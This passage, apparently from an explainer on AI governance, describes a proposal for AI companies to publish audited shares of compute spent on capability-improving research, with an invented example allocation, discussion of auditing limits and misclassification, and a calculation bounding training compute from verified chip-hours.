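1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and details such as who ran it and on what data.
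2. It converts the different chips to a common unit and classifies each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable. It also estimates how much compute was idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with the chip conversion rates, an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the research it classed as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

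In their invented example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for research that improves capabilities, 19 per cent for serving customers and 4 per cent for other research. Another 7 per cent is idle, and the rest goes to safeguards and to customer work that feeds back into training.

Research compute may drive progress that a training total doesn't reflect. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have given its faster researchers more compute for experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. If that is right, a rule that limited research compute could slow progress more than one that counted only the compute in each released model.

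The proposal has some of the same weaknesses as self-reported training compute. Lifland says that an auditor has to check that the compute it can see is used as claimed and that the company has no other compute. Dean and Larsen think the basic method wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but estimate that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. The boundary between research that improves capabilities and research that doesn't is also vague. To discourage companies from classifying research in their own favour, Dean and Larsen suggest publishing through a channel that carries legal liability, such as financial reports.

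An auditor can't tell from percentages alone whether a model crossed 10^25 FLOP. An auditor who also saw the total chip-hours could set an upper limit on training compute, which would help to find undeclared models. Suppose a company's verified records showed only 4 million H100-hours on work that improves capabilities. Even at 60 per cent of the chips' 16-bit peak speed, that is about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, too little to train a model above the threshold in that period.
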